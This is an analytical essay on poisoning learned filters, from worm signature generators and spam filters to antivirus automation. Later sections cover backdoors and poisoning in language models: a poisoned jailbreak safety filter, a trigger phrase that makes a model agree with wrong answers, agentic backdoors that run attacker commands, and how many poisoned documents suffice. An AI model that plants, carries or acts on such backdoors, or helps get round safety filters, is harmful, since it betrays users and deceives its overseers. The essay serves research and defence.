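*Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) examines a case in between, in which an attacker adds correctly labelled samples to a random stream and the learner may decline to answer. Declining counts as an error only on the random samples. If the learner knows the distribution of the random samples, it can keep its errors growing only logarithmically with the number of rounds, T. If it doesn't, errors proportional to at least √T are sometimes unavoidable, even for very simple families of rules. Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000. This suggests that an accurate record of normal traffic would help the defender a great deal, but the innocuous pools that serve as this record may be out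 of date or poisoned.

### What a count of mistakes leaves out

The 2008 bounds apply to a worst-case attacker who chooses the order of the samples and lets the learner see only one new sample before each prediction. They don't show how a generator will perform against a worm with random free bytes, for which Polygraph needed only three samples.

Counting mistakes also doesn't measure how far the worm spreads. In the earlier model with 1,000 monitored addresses, 400 misses let the worm infect 33 percent of vulnerable hosts. If all of the roughly 27 mistakes in the general bound were misses, the worm would infect about 2.7 percent. The general bound alone therefore doesn't make automatic signatures useless, although 2.7 percent of a million hosts is 27,000 machines. *On the Convergence Rates of Learning-based Signature Generation Schemes* (2019) directly models the race between an attacker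 who wants to capture a certain number of machines and a defender who learns from the traffic it collects.

The number of mistakes is sure to be finite only if the attacker can't change the true signature and the learner can update its rule after a mistake. Venkataraman and colleagues point out that the learner might otherwise never settle on a correct signature. An attacker who finds a second vulnerability can start the count of mistakes again.

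## Signatures derived from how the exploit works

Running the vulnerable program on a captured flow shows whether the flow takes control of the program and which of the flow's bytes are responsible. In 2005 and 2006, several research groups designed signature generators that use this information, which the bytes alone don't provide. These generators can work from a single copy of the worm and need no innocuous pool, so an attacker has much less training data to poison.

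### Following the attacker's bytes

Most of these designs rely on taint tracking. *Dynamic Taint Analysis for Automatic Detection, Analysis, and Signature Generation of Exploits* (Newsome and Song, 2005) describes TaintCheck, a tool that implements it. TaintCheck marks all data from the network as tainted and follows the marks as the program copies the data and computes with it. It raises an alarm when the program uses tainted data in a dangerous way, most often as the address of the next instruction to run. That address should come from the program itself, so if it comes from a request, someone has probably overwritten it.

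The following toy program is a simplified version of one in *Vigilante* (2005), by Costa, Crowcroft and colleagues. It receives a message, msg, whose bytes are numbered from 0:

```
1  a = msg[0]
2  a = a + 16
3  if a is not 49, skip line 4
4  copy msg into an 8-byte buffer, stopping at the first zero byte
5  continue at the saved address
```

The saved address takes up the four bytes directly after the buffer. The vulnerability is that line 4 never checks the message's length. The attacker sends an exclamation mark (character code 33), seven letters, a four-byte address and a zero byte, in that order.

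| Line | What happens | Effect on taint | Condition on the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1 | The message arrives | All of msg is tainted | |
| 1 | The program copies byte 0 | a becomes tainted | |
| 2 | It adds a constant | a stays tainted | |
| 3 | 33 + 16 = 49, so line 4 runs | None | msg[0] + 16 = 49 |
| 4 | It copies 12 bytes into a space for 8 | The buffer and the saved address become tainted | Bytes 1 to 11 are not zero |
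| 5 | It loads the saved address | Alarm | |

Copying tainted data taints the destination, and a calculation gives a tainted result if any of its inputs is tainted. Constants in the program are untainted. The tool can also record where each tainted value came from, so in this case it can report that bytes 8 to 11 of the message supplied the address. Taint tracking doesn't use the last column of the table, but Vigilante later builds its filter from that column.

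TaintCheck detected all six attacks that Newsome and Song tested, including three real exploits. In its default configuration, it raised no false alarms on any of the programs they monitored, including a name server that handled 158,855 recorded queries.

TaintCheck made programs much slower. Compressing a file took 305 seconds instead of 8.2, about 37 times as long, although an early optimisation reduced this to 24 times. A web server took about 25 milliseconds to deliver a small page instead of one millisecond. Servers can check only a sample of their requests and still give an early warning. If a tenth of all vulnerable servers each checked a tenth of their requests, Newsome and Song expected the first detection after the worm had compromised about 100 servers.

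### TaintCheck's three-byte signature

When TaintCheck detects an attack, it can identify the value that overwrote the address. The three most significant bytes of that value are usually the same in every copy of a worm that injects code, so Newsome and Song proposed using them as a signature.

Three bytes are often distinctive enough for a signature in web traffic, which is mostly text. The three bytes for the ATPhttpd exploit occurred in only one of 59,250 connections recorded over a week, a false positive rate of 0.0017 percent. On a site with a million requests a day, the signature would block about 17 legitimate requests daily.

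But the attacker chooses the value that overwrites the address. Chung and Mok point out that an attacker can replace the address in a real exploit with three bytes from a request customers send. In the toy program, the attacker could write "ord" over most of the saved address. The program would then try to jump to a meaningless address, and TaintCheck would correctly raise an alarm. The resulting signature, "ord", would block every request for the shop's order page.

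The alarm shows that the attacker's bytes reached the address, but not that the address leads to any worm code. An allergy attacker can therefore use any value, not just the working address that a worm needs to spread. Based on a theoretical analysis, Chung and Mok consider this signature method open to an allergy attack.

Newsome and Song had already suggested a check that could expose such a signature by running matching requests under TaintCheck to see whether they contain an attack. A customer's request for the order page would match "ord" without overwriting any address, so the system could withdraw the signature. The check would also work for a date that no customer had yet used, as long as the system kept testing matching requests after deployment.

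### How Vigilante computes a filter

Vigilante derives its signature, which its designers call a filter, by replaying the attack and recording every condition on the message that determines which instructions run next, up to the point where the program reaches the flaw. For the toy program, these are the conditions in the last column of the table. A message matches the filter if its first byte is an exclamation mark and its next 11 bytes are not zero. In the journal version of *Vigilante*, Costa, Crowcroft and colleagues (2008) call this procedure vulnerability condition slicing.

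The attack with "ord" fails here because the program compares the overwritten address only with zero, so "ord" doesn't become part of the filter. An ordinary request that begins with "GET" doesn't match, whatever else it contains. Red herrings in the free bytes fail for the same reason, unless the program branches on those bytes before the exploit takes control.

Vigilante also protects computers from false alerts. A computer that detects an attack sends out an alert containing the attack messages and the position of the bytes that take control. Each recipient replaces those bytes with the address of a harmless test function, then replays the messages to its own copy of the program in a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the real one. If the test function runs, the vulnerability is real.

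Chung and Mok give three reasons for thinking that Vigilante is not vulnerable to the allergy attack:

- It works out which properties of the input the attack needs.
- Its detectors have no false positives.
- Detection and filtering depend largely on the same property, the ability to put the program in a dangerous state.

The second reason needs a small correction, because Costa and colleagues acknowledge that taint tracking has a small false positive rate, and the replay removes the false alarms. The whole judgement is also based on Vigilante's published design, not on a test.

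The guarantee that a filter blocks no harmless messages also depends on the state the program was in when Vigilante generated the filter. According to Costa and colleagues, any message that matches could exploit the program in that state. The same message might be harmless in another state. An allergy attacker would therefore need a flaw that makes an ordinary request dangerous only after the program has been put in an unusual state, which seems much harder to find than a popular web address.

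A cruder form of disruption remains possible. Vigilante suspends the vulnerable program while it generates a filter, so an attacker with a new exploit could cause a short interruption. The measurements suggest how short it would be. Costa and colleagues tested Vigilante on Slammer, Code Red and Blaster, a worm that attacked a standard Windows service:

| Worm | Generating the alert | Verifying it | Generating the filter | Processor time used by interception and filters |
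|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 18 ms | 10 ms | 24 ms | 0.16% |
| Blaster | 206 ms | 18 ms | 273 ms | 0.7% |
| Code Red | 2,667 ms | 75 ms | 3,402 ms | 1.92% |

Even for Code Red, Vigilante needed about six seconds and one attack to produce a filter, far less than Polygraph with clustering. In simulations with these timings, the worms infected less than 5 percent of vulnerable hosts if one in 1,000 of those hosts ran a detector, even when infected machines flooded the network with false alerts.

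### When one execution path is too narrow

Vigilante's basic filter matches only messages that send the program down the same path as the captured attack. In the toy program, it requires 11 nonzero bytes after the exclamation mark because the captured message overwrote the whole address. But eight such bytes are enough to write past the end of the buffer, and some exploits need to change only part of an address. The filter for Slammer would similarly have missed variants with shorter messages.

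Costa and colleagues therefore add a second, more general filter, which leaves out conditions that are probably unnecessary. Vigilante blocks a message that matches both filters. If a message matches only the general filter, Vigilante runs it through the slow detector before deciding whether to block it, so a mistake in the general filter delays a normal request instead of blocking it.

The general filter for Slammer covered every variant of the attack. The filters for Blaster and Code Red missed some variants, because the attacker could still move certain parts of the message to other positions.

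Brumley, Newsome and colleagues (2006), in *Towards Automatic Generation of Vulnerability-Based Signatures*, set out to describe the flaw itself, so that one signature would cover every way of exploiting it. They start from a vulnerability condition, c, which defines what counts as unsafe, such as writing outside the memory set aside for a buffer. For a program P, the ideal signature matches exactly the inputs in the set

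L = {x : running P on x violates safety as defined by c}.

One example is a small program that reads a ten-byte request. The request must start with "g" or "G", followed by any number of spaces and a web address. The program sets aside four bytes for the address, so an address of five characters overflows the buffer. An attacker can choose either letter and use zero to four spaces, which gives ten paths to the same flaw.

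A filter based on one attack covers only one of these ten paths. A worm could use the paths in turn, much as it drops red herrings, and the defender would need a new sample for each one. Brumley and colleagues instead analyse the program's code to find further paths, so the signature can become more general without more samples. Because the paths are part of the program, the worm's author cannot add more of them the way they can keep adding decoys to a message.

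The researchers compare three ways of writing such a signature:

| Form | In the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A program | The relevant code, with a check before each write to the buffer | Loops may make matching take an unlimited time |
| A set of conditions without loops | "g" or "G", then zero to four spaces, then five characters that are not spaces | It covers loops only up to a fixed number of repetitions |
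| A regular expression, a text pattern of the kind many IDSs already use | A pattern for the same characters | It cannot express conditions such as a correct checksum |

(The program printed in the paper checks the position in the request instead of the length of the web address, so it would also flag some harmless requests.)

In general, only the first form can be exact. For the other two, Brumley and colleagues choose to accept false negatives but no false positives. If their analysis is correct, an allergy attack fails because no sample can make the signature match a harmless request. They also describe how to make the opposite choice, a signature that catches every exploit but may match some normal requests. An attacker with a working exploit could try to trigger the deployment of such a signature.

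Signatures of this kind can also describe flaws that have no distinctive bytes. In the libpng case, the missing palette determines which part of the library's code runs, so analyzing that code could in principle produce the condition that Polygraph and Hamsa could not express.

### Testing the program from outside

Taint tracking is slow because it follows every instruction. Newsome and Song mentioned a simpler way to find out which parts of a request matter, which is to change some of its bits and see whether the exploit still works.

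*Packet Vaccine* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2006) applies this idea. The system first randomizes any strings in a suspicious packet that look like memory addresses. If the packet contains an exploit that relies on one of those addresses, the program will probably jump to an invalid address and crash. The system then sends more variants of the packet to find which properties it needs to cause the crash, and builds the signature from those properties.

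In the toy program, changing the exclamation mark prevents the crash, but changing one of the seven letters to another letter makes no difference. The signature therefore includes the exclamation mark but not the letters. This is a black-box method, which uses only the program's responses and doesn't trace its instructions. It takes less computation as a result, but its findings cover only the variants tested. In the example with ten paths, the method would have to test "G" to show that it works as well as "g".

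Harmless requests don't poison this method because they don't crash the program. Replacing the address with "ord" should also achieve little, since the method randomises the address and looks for what else the attack needs.

### Where these methods fail

All these methods need a copy of the vulnerable program, and its version and settings can affect the result. Newsome and Song note that an attack may fail against the version a site is monitoring but succeed against another. To be certain that a request is harmless, the site would have to test it on every version it wants to protect. Vigilante's test copy must also have the same settings as the copy in use, because some flaws can be exploited only in certain configurations. A generator that reads only network traffic avoids this work, which matters to an organisation that runs hundreds of different programs.

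Taint tracking can also lose track of the attacker's data. If a program sets y to 0 when x is 0 and to 1 when x is 1, it has in effect copied x to y, but TaintCheck doesn't mark y as tainted because 0 and 1 are constants in the program. Translation tables cause the same problem, and Microsoft's IIS web server used one to convert text between character encodings. TaintCheck ignores this kind of influence by design, since normal requests affect a program's decisions all the time.

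An attack may do harm without taking over the program's flow of instructions. The PHP worm that exploited Limbo, for example, overwrites no address. TaintCheck would probably not detect it with its default settings, which monitor jump addresses and format strings, the templates that control how a program prints text. TaintCheck can also check the arguments of system calls, the program's requests to the operating system, but Newsome and Song turned this off for the call that starts other programs because Apache normally passes it part of a web address. Vigilante checks critical arguments like these and relies on the replay to remove false alarms.

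## What later data-poisoning research shares with this work

Researchers have since found attacks on spam filters and language models that closely resemble the worm attacks, though some of the similarities are weaker than they first appear. Running the vulnerable program can show whether a request is an attack. A spam filter has no such test, because spam doesn't crash a program, so it has to learn from labelled examples, and anyone can send it mail. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn from web pages that anyone can write.

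### Poisoning a spam filter

In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes labels each message as spam, ham (legitimate mail) or unsure. It scores words by how often they occur in spam and in ham, then combines the scores of the most indicative words in a message. Like Polygraph's Bayes signature, SpamBayes treats the words as independent.

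The attacker sends messages that the filter learns from as spam. Because that label is correct, the attacker is a delusive adversary. Newsome and colleagues had described the user who marks mail as spam as an accurate but "expensive" initial classifier. Even a user who labeled every message correctly would not help against this attack.

In the dictionary attack, each message contains an entire English dictionary of 98,568 words. The filter then treats ordinary words as signs of spam. A simplified word score shows why a few messages are enough:

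score = (share of spam with the word) / (share of spam with the word + share of ham with the word)

Suppose a company trains its filter on 5,000 spam and 5,000 ham messages, and the attacker adds 100 dictionary messages:

| Word | Ham messages with it | Spam messages with it, before | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "please" | 2,500 | 2,000 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| "invoice" | 50 | 5 | 0.09 | 0.67 |

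The attack hardly changes the score of a common word. But only five spam messages contained "invoice" before the attack, so 100 more turn the word from a sign of legitimate mail into a sign of spam. Legitimate mail contains many fairly rare words like this.

In the experiments, adding 101 attack messages to a training set of 10,000, about 1 percent, made the filter so inaccurate that most users would have gained nothing from it. A list of 90,000 common words from newsgroup posts worked better than the dictionary because it included slang and misspellings. Although the attack messages were few, their length made the attack less discreet. When they made up 2 percent of the messages, they contained six to seven times as many words as all the original mail together.

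The focused attack blocks one particular message. A contractor might send spam containing the names of a competitor's products and staff, so that the filter hides the competitor's bid. With 300 attack messages and a training set of 5,000, an attacker who guessed 30 percent of the words in the target message changed its classification 60 percent of the time. (The paper gives 300 as 16 percent of the training mail, but it is 6 percent of 5,000.) With 100 attack messages and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified the target 32 percent of the time.

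The attack on SpamBayes has the same goal as the allergy attack, which is to make a filter block legitimate content, but it targets a different kind of learner. Autograph needs only one bad fragment to block every request that contains it, whereas SpamBayes weighs many words, so the attacker has to guess a good part of the message. The damage is also easier to undo, because a user can find a legitimate email, such as a bid, in the spam folder but can't recover a request that an IDS has dropped.

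### Rejecting messages that do harm

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. Before learning from a new message, the filter trains on 20 other messages, once with the new message and once without, and compares the errors on a further 50. It repeats this with five random samples and discards the new message if it causes too many extra errors.

On average, each dictionary message reduced the number of ham messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8, while an ordinary spam message reduced it by at most 4.4. Rejecting messages above a threshold between these values removed every dictionary message and none of the 120 ordinary spam messages. The researchers call these results preliminary.

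RONI couldn't tell focused attack messages from ordinary spam. The focused attack harms a message that hasn't arrived yet, so the harm may not show up in old mail. For the same reason, a worm signature that matches next week's date passes a test on recorded traffic. Both tests measure damage correctly, but only on data from before the damage occurs.

Their second defence adjusts the filter's thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and ham, so a higher threshold may still separate them, provided most spam continues to outscore most ham. The correlated outlier attack on Polygraph is designed to reverse that order for selected requests, which no threshold can correct.

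### An allergy attack on a safety filter

The closest modern counterpart of a signature generator is Rapid Response, a system that protects language models from jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer harmful requests it should refuse. It collects new jailbreaks, has a language model write variants of them, and retrains a filter on the results. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic uses this method among its safeguards. They attacked a version built from published software, with Meta's Llama Guard 4 as the filter.

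An attacker could poison about 1 percent of the training data by manipulating 18 of the collected jailbreaks. The retrained filter blocked 98 percent of harmless questions about professional law. In another test, it blocked 95 percent of harmless questions that mentioned ChatGPT but fewer than 12 percent of those that mentioned rival products. Without poisoning, the filter blocked almost none.

The manipulated jailbreaks still work as jailbreaks, so the system is right to collect them. The error comes afterwards, when harmless questions enter the training data labeled "unsafe". FLIPS failed in much the same way, because its learner took the wrong content from what its detector had correctly detected.

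However, the filter generalises much further than a signature does, and it blocked law questions that it hadn't been trained on. This makes the attack broader but less precise. Across the five subjects tested, the filter also blocked an average of 4.7 percent of questions on subjects the attacker hadn't chosen.

### Planted to be dropped, planted to be used

A red herring is a spurious feature, one that correlates with a label in the training data but is unrelated to what the label means. Spurious features also arise by accident, like the timestamps that misled Polygraph and Hamsa in the libpng tests. Red herrings correspond less closely to backdoors, the attack that dominates recent research.

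*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a simple example of a backdoor. A model learns to answer questions about capital cities correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. But in some of the training examples, the question begins with "Quartz ledger:" and the answer agrees with the user. After training, if a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model answers "Quito" when the question begins with that phrase and "Lima" when it doesn't. The phrase is the trigger, and agreeing with the user's wrong answer is the payload.

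Red herrings in worm signatures and backdoors in image classifiers both pass ordinary tests. A signature full of red herrings matches no more normal traffic than the correct one. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), backdoors worked at least 96.7 percent of the time, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most 3.3 percentage points.

Red herring attacks and backdoor attacks both plant a feature in the training data, but a worm's author later leaves the red herring out, while a backdoor's author brings the trigger back. The red herring is also easier to remove. Polygraph needs only one captured worm flow without it to drop it from a conjunction signature, whereas a model can learn from many clean examples without the trigger and still keep the backdoor, because those examples are consistent with it.

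Huang and colleagues also describe a backdoor that looks like a red herring in reverse. The attacker takes harmless texts about some subject, such as Harry Potter, removes every mention of it, and gets the edited texts into the training data as unsafe examples. The filter learns to treat the subject as a sign of safety. When the attacker adds mentions of the subject to harmful requests, the filter misses up to 96 percent of them.

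Polygraph's conjunction signatures would be immune to this because they contain only tokens that must be present. For the same reason, they could not describe the libpng worm's missing palette. A learner that can infer from what is absent can describe more attacks, but an attacker can mislead it in more ways.

### Correct labels and a smaller share of the class

After the SpamBayes attacks, researchers moved to more general learners. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012) attacked a method that separates two classes of examples with a boundary. By 2017, researchers were planting backdoors in image classifiers, at first often with mislabelled images. A person checking the data could notice the wrong labels, so researchers developed clean-label attacks, in which the attacker alters the images but every label remains correct.

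A clean-label attacker and a delusive worm author work under the same restriction, but the worm author has far more influence. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), two clean-label backdoors worked only 48 and 2 percent of the time when the attacker altered a tenth of the images in the target class, so the researchers raised the share to half for their main tests. In *Paragraph*, the worm author writes every sample in the target class.

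In image research, correct labels help poisoned images get past a human reviewer, while *Paragraph* uses them to show that even a perfect initial classifier would not protect the learner.

A worm author must include certain bytes to exploit the vulnerability, a constraint that spammers and people who poison web pages don't face.

### How much poison a language model needs

Researchers long measured poisoning as a share of the training data. By that standard, a large language model seems hard to poison, because even 0.1 percent of its training text is an enormous amount.

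Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch to test how many poisoned documents an attack needs. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and the larger ones were trained on more text. The poisoned documents were designed to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. This backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016 percent for the largest.

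The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) partly replicated this with a backdoor that makes a model take a hidden action. In 161 fine-tuning runs, the number of poisoned examples predicted success, but their share of the data did not. However, no run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up almost half the data. The evidence that the required number stays constant is also weaker here, because the amount of clean data varied only fourfold.

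The share of poisoned examples still affected whether the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the successful backdoors also activated without the trigger in more than 2 percent of cases.

The main objection to the figure of 250 is that it is easy to teach a model to produce gibberish. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes this point and adds that the tested models were much smaller than the leading ones. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that harder behaviours may need more data. They also report that the backdoors they planted during initial training did not survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

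Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor that did survive, but it needed far more poison. The backdoor made a model that operates a computer run a command the attacker chose. They counted an attack as successful if the model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts. With a rare string as the trigger and 0.1 percent of the training text poisoned, the attack succeeded on 20 percent of prompts. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed, it succeeded on 1.4 percent.

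Hu and colleagues' result shows that 250 is not a general threshold, but it doesn't refute the claim about constant numbers. They kept the total amount of text fixed, so the count and the share fell together, and they trained only one model at each of the lower rates. In *ToxScreen* (2026), the outcome also depended on the model. A backdoor that causes wrong classifications worked almost every time in 1- and 4-billion-parameter models, but only 2 to 15 percent of the time in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

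Researchers also disagree about whether larger models are more vulnerable. When Hu and colleagues used a trigger that occurs in ordinary file paths, their attack succeeded on 13 percent of prompts in their smallest model and 93 percent in their largest. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found the opposite with poison that made models favour one company over another. After fine-tuning, their smallest model kept about 40 percent of the effect, while models ten times as large kept less than 15 percent. The two studies planted different behaviours, which may explain the difference.

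### Share or count

The worm systems already show that neither measure fits every learner:

| Learner | What the attacker needs | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| EarlyBird | The same string from 30 senders to 30 receivers | Count |
| Polygraph with clustering | At least three flows in a cluster | Count |
| Polygraph's Bayes signature | A token in at least a fifth of the suspicious pool | Share |
| SpamBayes | About 1 percent of the training mail | Share |
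| Language model, gibberish backdoor | About 250 documents | Count |

In the "invoice" example, 100 attack messages raised the score to 0.67. If the company had ten times as much mail in the same proportions, those 100 messages would raise it only to 0.23, and the attacker would need 1,000 to reach 0.67. Each legitimate message containing "invoice" is evidence against the attack. A backdoor's trigger may never occur in clean text, so more clean text adds no such evidence. Polygraph's clustering can have a similar effect, because unrelated flows go into other clusters and don't affect the attacker's three.

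On this explanation, share should matter again when the attacker wants to damage a language model's ordinary answers. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse models became at predicting clean text when part of their training text was corrupted. The damage approximately followed

Δ ≈ C εᵃ,

where ε is the poisoned share and C and a depend on the model and how long it has trained. A smooth theory would predict a = 2, so that halving the poison would cut the damage to a quarter. The measured exponents were not whole numbers and changed during training. Either way, adding clean text lowers ε and so reduces the damage.

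Even so, clean data can sometimes help the attacker. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. The resulting model answered in German on 72 percent of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others.

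Their explanation is that "Michael" and the task of listing numbers always occur together in the poisoned data, so the model can't learn from that data which of them goes with German. The clean lists contain the task without the name, so the model can learn that German goes with the name. Similarly, the innocuous pool contains "GET" without "xyzzy", which lets a signature generator rule out "GET".

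A fixed amount of poison can have no effect in one training set and a strong effect in another. A test like RONI, which judges each sample with a small set of other data, could therefore clear samples that become harmful later. However, Clarke and colleagues still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples, no matter how much clean data they added.

A count of documents in the training set also doesn't measure the attacker's work. Graf and colleagues estimated what would happen to comments planted on web pages. They found comment sections on 3.4 percent of pages. Text extraction kept 71.9 percent of the comments, and 5.5 percent of the remaining pages passed the quality filters. Together, these figures give an attempt on a randomly chosen page a 0.13 percent chance of reaching the training data, so an attacker would have to try 100,000 to a million pages to get 250 documents in. An attacker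 who skipped pages without comments would need far fewer. The researchers simulated all of this and posted nothing on real websites.

The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports that an attacker could have poisoned 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images, for about $60. That share amounts to some 40,000 images.

For a worm, the cost is mostly space, and the 400 red herrings in *Paragraph* cost nothing extra because they fitted into existing padding.

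### Defences without a string to look for

RONI would probably do badly against backdoors, because it looks for samples that reduce accuracy, and backdoor samples barely reduce it. Newer filters look for other signs. The one in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) chooses a clean subset of the training data, relying on the fact that image classifiers learn poisoned samples at a different pace from clean ones. It reliably excluded the poison when at least 5 percent of the data was poisoned. At 1 percent, it was slightly more likely to let some through, though the backdoor still worked less than 5 percent of the time. In Souly and colleagues' largest models, the poisoned share of the data was thousands of times smaller than 1 percent.

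Searching for suspicious strings, as the worm systems did, is less useful against later poisoning attacks. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger is the length of the input, so there is no trigger string to find. On average, 90 poisoned samples were enough to make that backdoor work 91 percent of the time. Hu and colleagues hid their rule in documents that looked like ordinary technical writing. Rewriting the training text with another model helps against some attacks. Graf and colleagues found that it removed gibberish but kept about two-thirds of the planted false claims.

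Developers can also examine the finished model. *ToxScreen* tries to detect whether someone has poisoned it, and *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* looks for the trigger in the parameters that fine-tuning changed. A language model has no separate rule to delete, unlike a worm filter, where an administrator can read a bad signature and remove it. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text weakened their backdoors only slowly.

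Hu and colleagues think controlling what the model does is more practical. A developer can restrict which commands the model may run, require a person to approve risky ones, and check each command before it takes effect. Taint tracking is also based on what a request does, but it detects one well-defined violation, whereas a harmful command may look just like a useful one.

### Minutes and months

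A signature generator has only minutes to produce a new rule. Nelson and colleagues assumed that an organisation would retrain its spam filter about once a week. Developers of large language models may take months to replace a model.

How often a system updates its rule affects which attacks are worthwhile. With weekly updates, a single red herring gives an attacker a week of undetected traffic, so the attacker hardly needs more. Dropping 400 of them, one after each update, would take almost eight years. A backdoor becomes more attractive the longer a system keeps the same rule, because the attacker can wait for the right moment to use it.

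Slow training also gives the defender time. Souly and colleagues point out that the attacker has to commit to the poisoned samples first, and the defender can then study both the data and the finished model. A signature generator has to work during an outbreak, when there is no time to study its training data.

### Resemblance and influence

The SpamBayes attacks are clearly linked to earlier research on worms. Nelson and colleagues describe them using the classification from *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, a paper that several of them had written two years earlier with intrusion detection as its main example. *Paragraph* had also predicted that its attacks would work against Bayesian spam filters. Blaine Nelson later co-wrote the 2012 paper on support vector machines, which Halder and colleagues cite as early work on poisoning.

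The connection is much harder to trace in research on language models. Souly and colleagues cite none of the worm papers, nor the SpamBayes attacks. They cite a 2017 paper on image classifiers for the idea of a backdoor. Dawn Song co-wrote that paper as well as *Polygraph* and *Paragraph*, but a shared author doesn't show that one line of work led to the other. The resemblance could have arisen independently, since anyone who attacks a system that learns from public data is likely to try misleading examples.

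The gap in the citations has led to a mistaken claim of novelty. Huang and colleagues restrict their attacker to changing the malicious samples, with no control over the harmless data or the labels. Newsome and colleagues had studied this constraint in 2006, and Nelson and colleagues in 2008, but Huang and colleagues call it "unexplored by prior work".

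## Testing an automatic rule generator today

In March 2013, an attack much like the allergy attack hit Microsoft's antivirus software. Antivirus programs search files instead of network flows, but their makers also generate signatures automatically, because new malicious programs appear too fast for people to analyse each one. More recently, researchers have used language models to generate detection rules from material that attackers can write.

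### The attack on Microsoft's automation

On 6 March 2013, someone poisoned Microsoft's automatic systems with hundreds of crafted files. The next day, the company's antivirus software began to report three legitimate programs as malicious, including an installer for a Brother printer. Jia and Batchelder (2013), who worked for Microsoft, report in *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* that the mistake affected hundreds of thousands of customers and that the company released corrections within eight hours.

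The attacker took harmless files and inserted fragments of signatures that Microsoft and other companies already used. Batchelder and Jia (2013), in *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks*, count about 300 such files. The attacker uploaded them to VirusTotal, a website that scans files with many companies' products and shares the results with those companies.

In a simplified example, a printer installer contains "PRINTERSETUP", and "xyzzy" is an existing signature for a malicious program. The attacker uploads a file containing "PRINTERSETUPxyzzy". The rule generator finds "xyzzy", classifies the file as disguised malware and makes a new signature from "PRINTERSETUP". Every genuine copy of the installer then matches the new signature.

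In theory, FLIPS had the same flaw, since it could learn a signature from harmless content placed next to a real sign of an attack.

Microsoft's account proves that poisoned samples made a widely used product block legitimate software, but not that the attacker wanted to block those three programs. Batchelder and Jia didn't identify the attacker, and assumed the aim was to find weaknesses in the automation. From 29 April, about 2,000 junk files followed, built to have the same checksums (short numbers computed from a file's contents) as other files. One of them nearly made Microsoft flag a harmless program. Batchelder and Jia listed an attack on a chosen victim only as a future risk. When they searched three months of records for one, they found six suspicious events but nothing conclusive.

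### Demonstrations and allegations

Three years earlier, the antivirus company Kaspersky Lab had shown how easily a false detection spreads. *On the way to better testing*, published on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, describes how the company created 20 harmless files, added fake detections for ten of them to its own product and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal. After ten days, up to 14 other companies' products flagged the ten files.

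Kaspersky concluded that companies were copying each other's verdicts, although it accepted that overcautious detection methods probably explained some cases. Results for the ten files without fake detections could have distinguished the two explanations, but Kaspersky didn't report how many products flagged them. ESET's *kaspersky virus total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010) adds that several companies detected only one or two of the files. It seems clear that copying happened, but the figure of 14 overstates how common it was.

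The Russian company Dr.Web ran a similar trial. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that Dr.Web had sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and explained that they were harmless. Seven antivirus products flagged the files at once, and a week later half of the products flagged them.

Reuters published a much more serious claim in August 2015. According to iTnews' *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, two anonymous former Kaspersky employees alleged that the company had secretly doctored common files for more than ten years so that rival products would flag the originals. Kaspersky called the accusations "meritless and simply false" in a statement quoted in TechCentral.ie's *Kaspersky denies faking anti-virus info to thwart rivals* (2015). The company also said it had been a victim in November 2012, when an unknown party got it to misclassify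 files from the Steam gaming platform and two other firms. The allegation remains unproven. Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the attack on Microsoft, and the former employees gave no detailed account of any specific attack.

The same report partly supports the view that Microsoft wasn't the only target. A former chief technology officer of AVG recalled about four waves of doctored files a year for roughly four years, ending in early 2013. Avast found doctored network drivers, but neither company identified a culprit.

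Attackers can also exploit existing signatures without poisoning a generator. In *Automatically Inferring Malware Signatures for Anti-Virus Assisted Attacks*, Wressnegger, Freeman and colleagues (2017) changed malicious files and rescanned them to work out which bytes five antivirus products looked for. They then put these byte patterns into harmless programs. The products flagged 68 percent of the combinations overall, with rates ranging from 23 to 95 percent across products.

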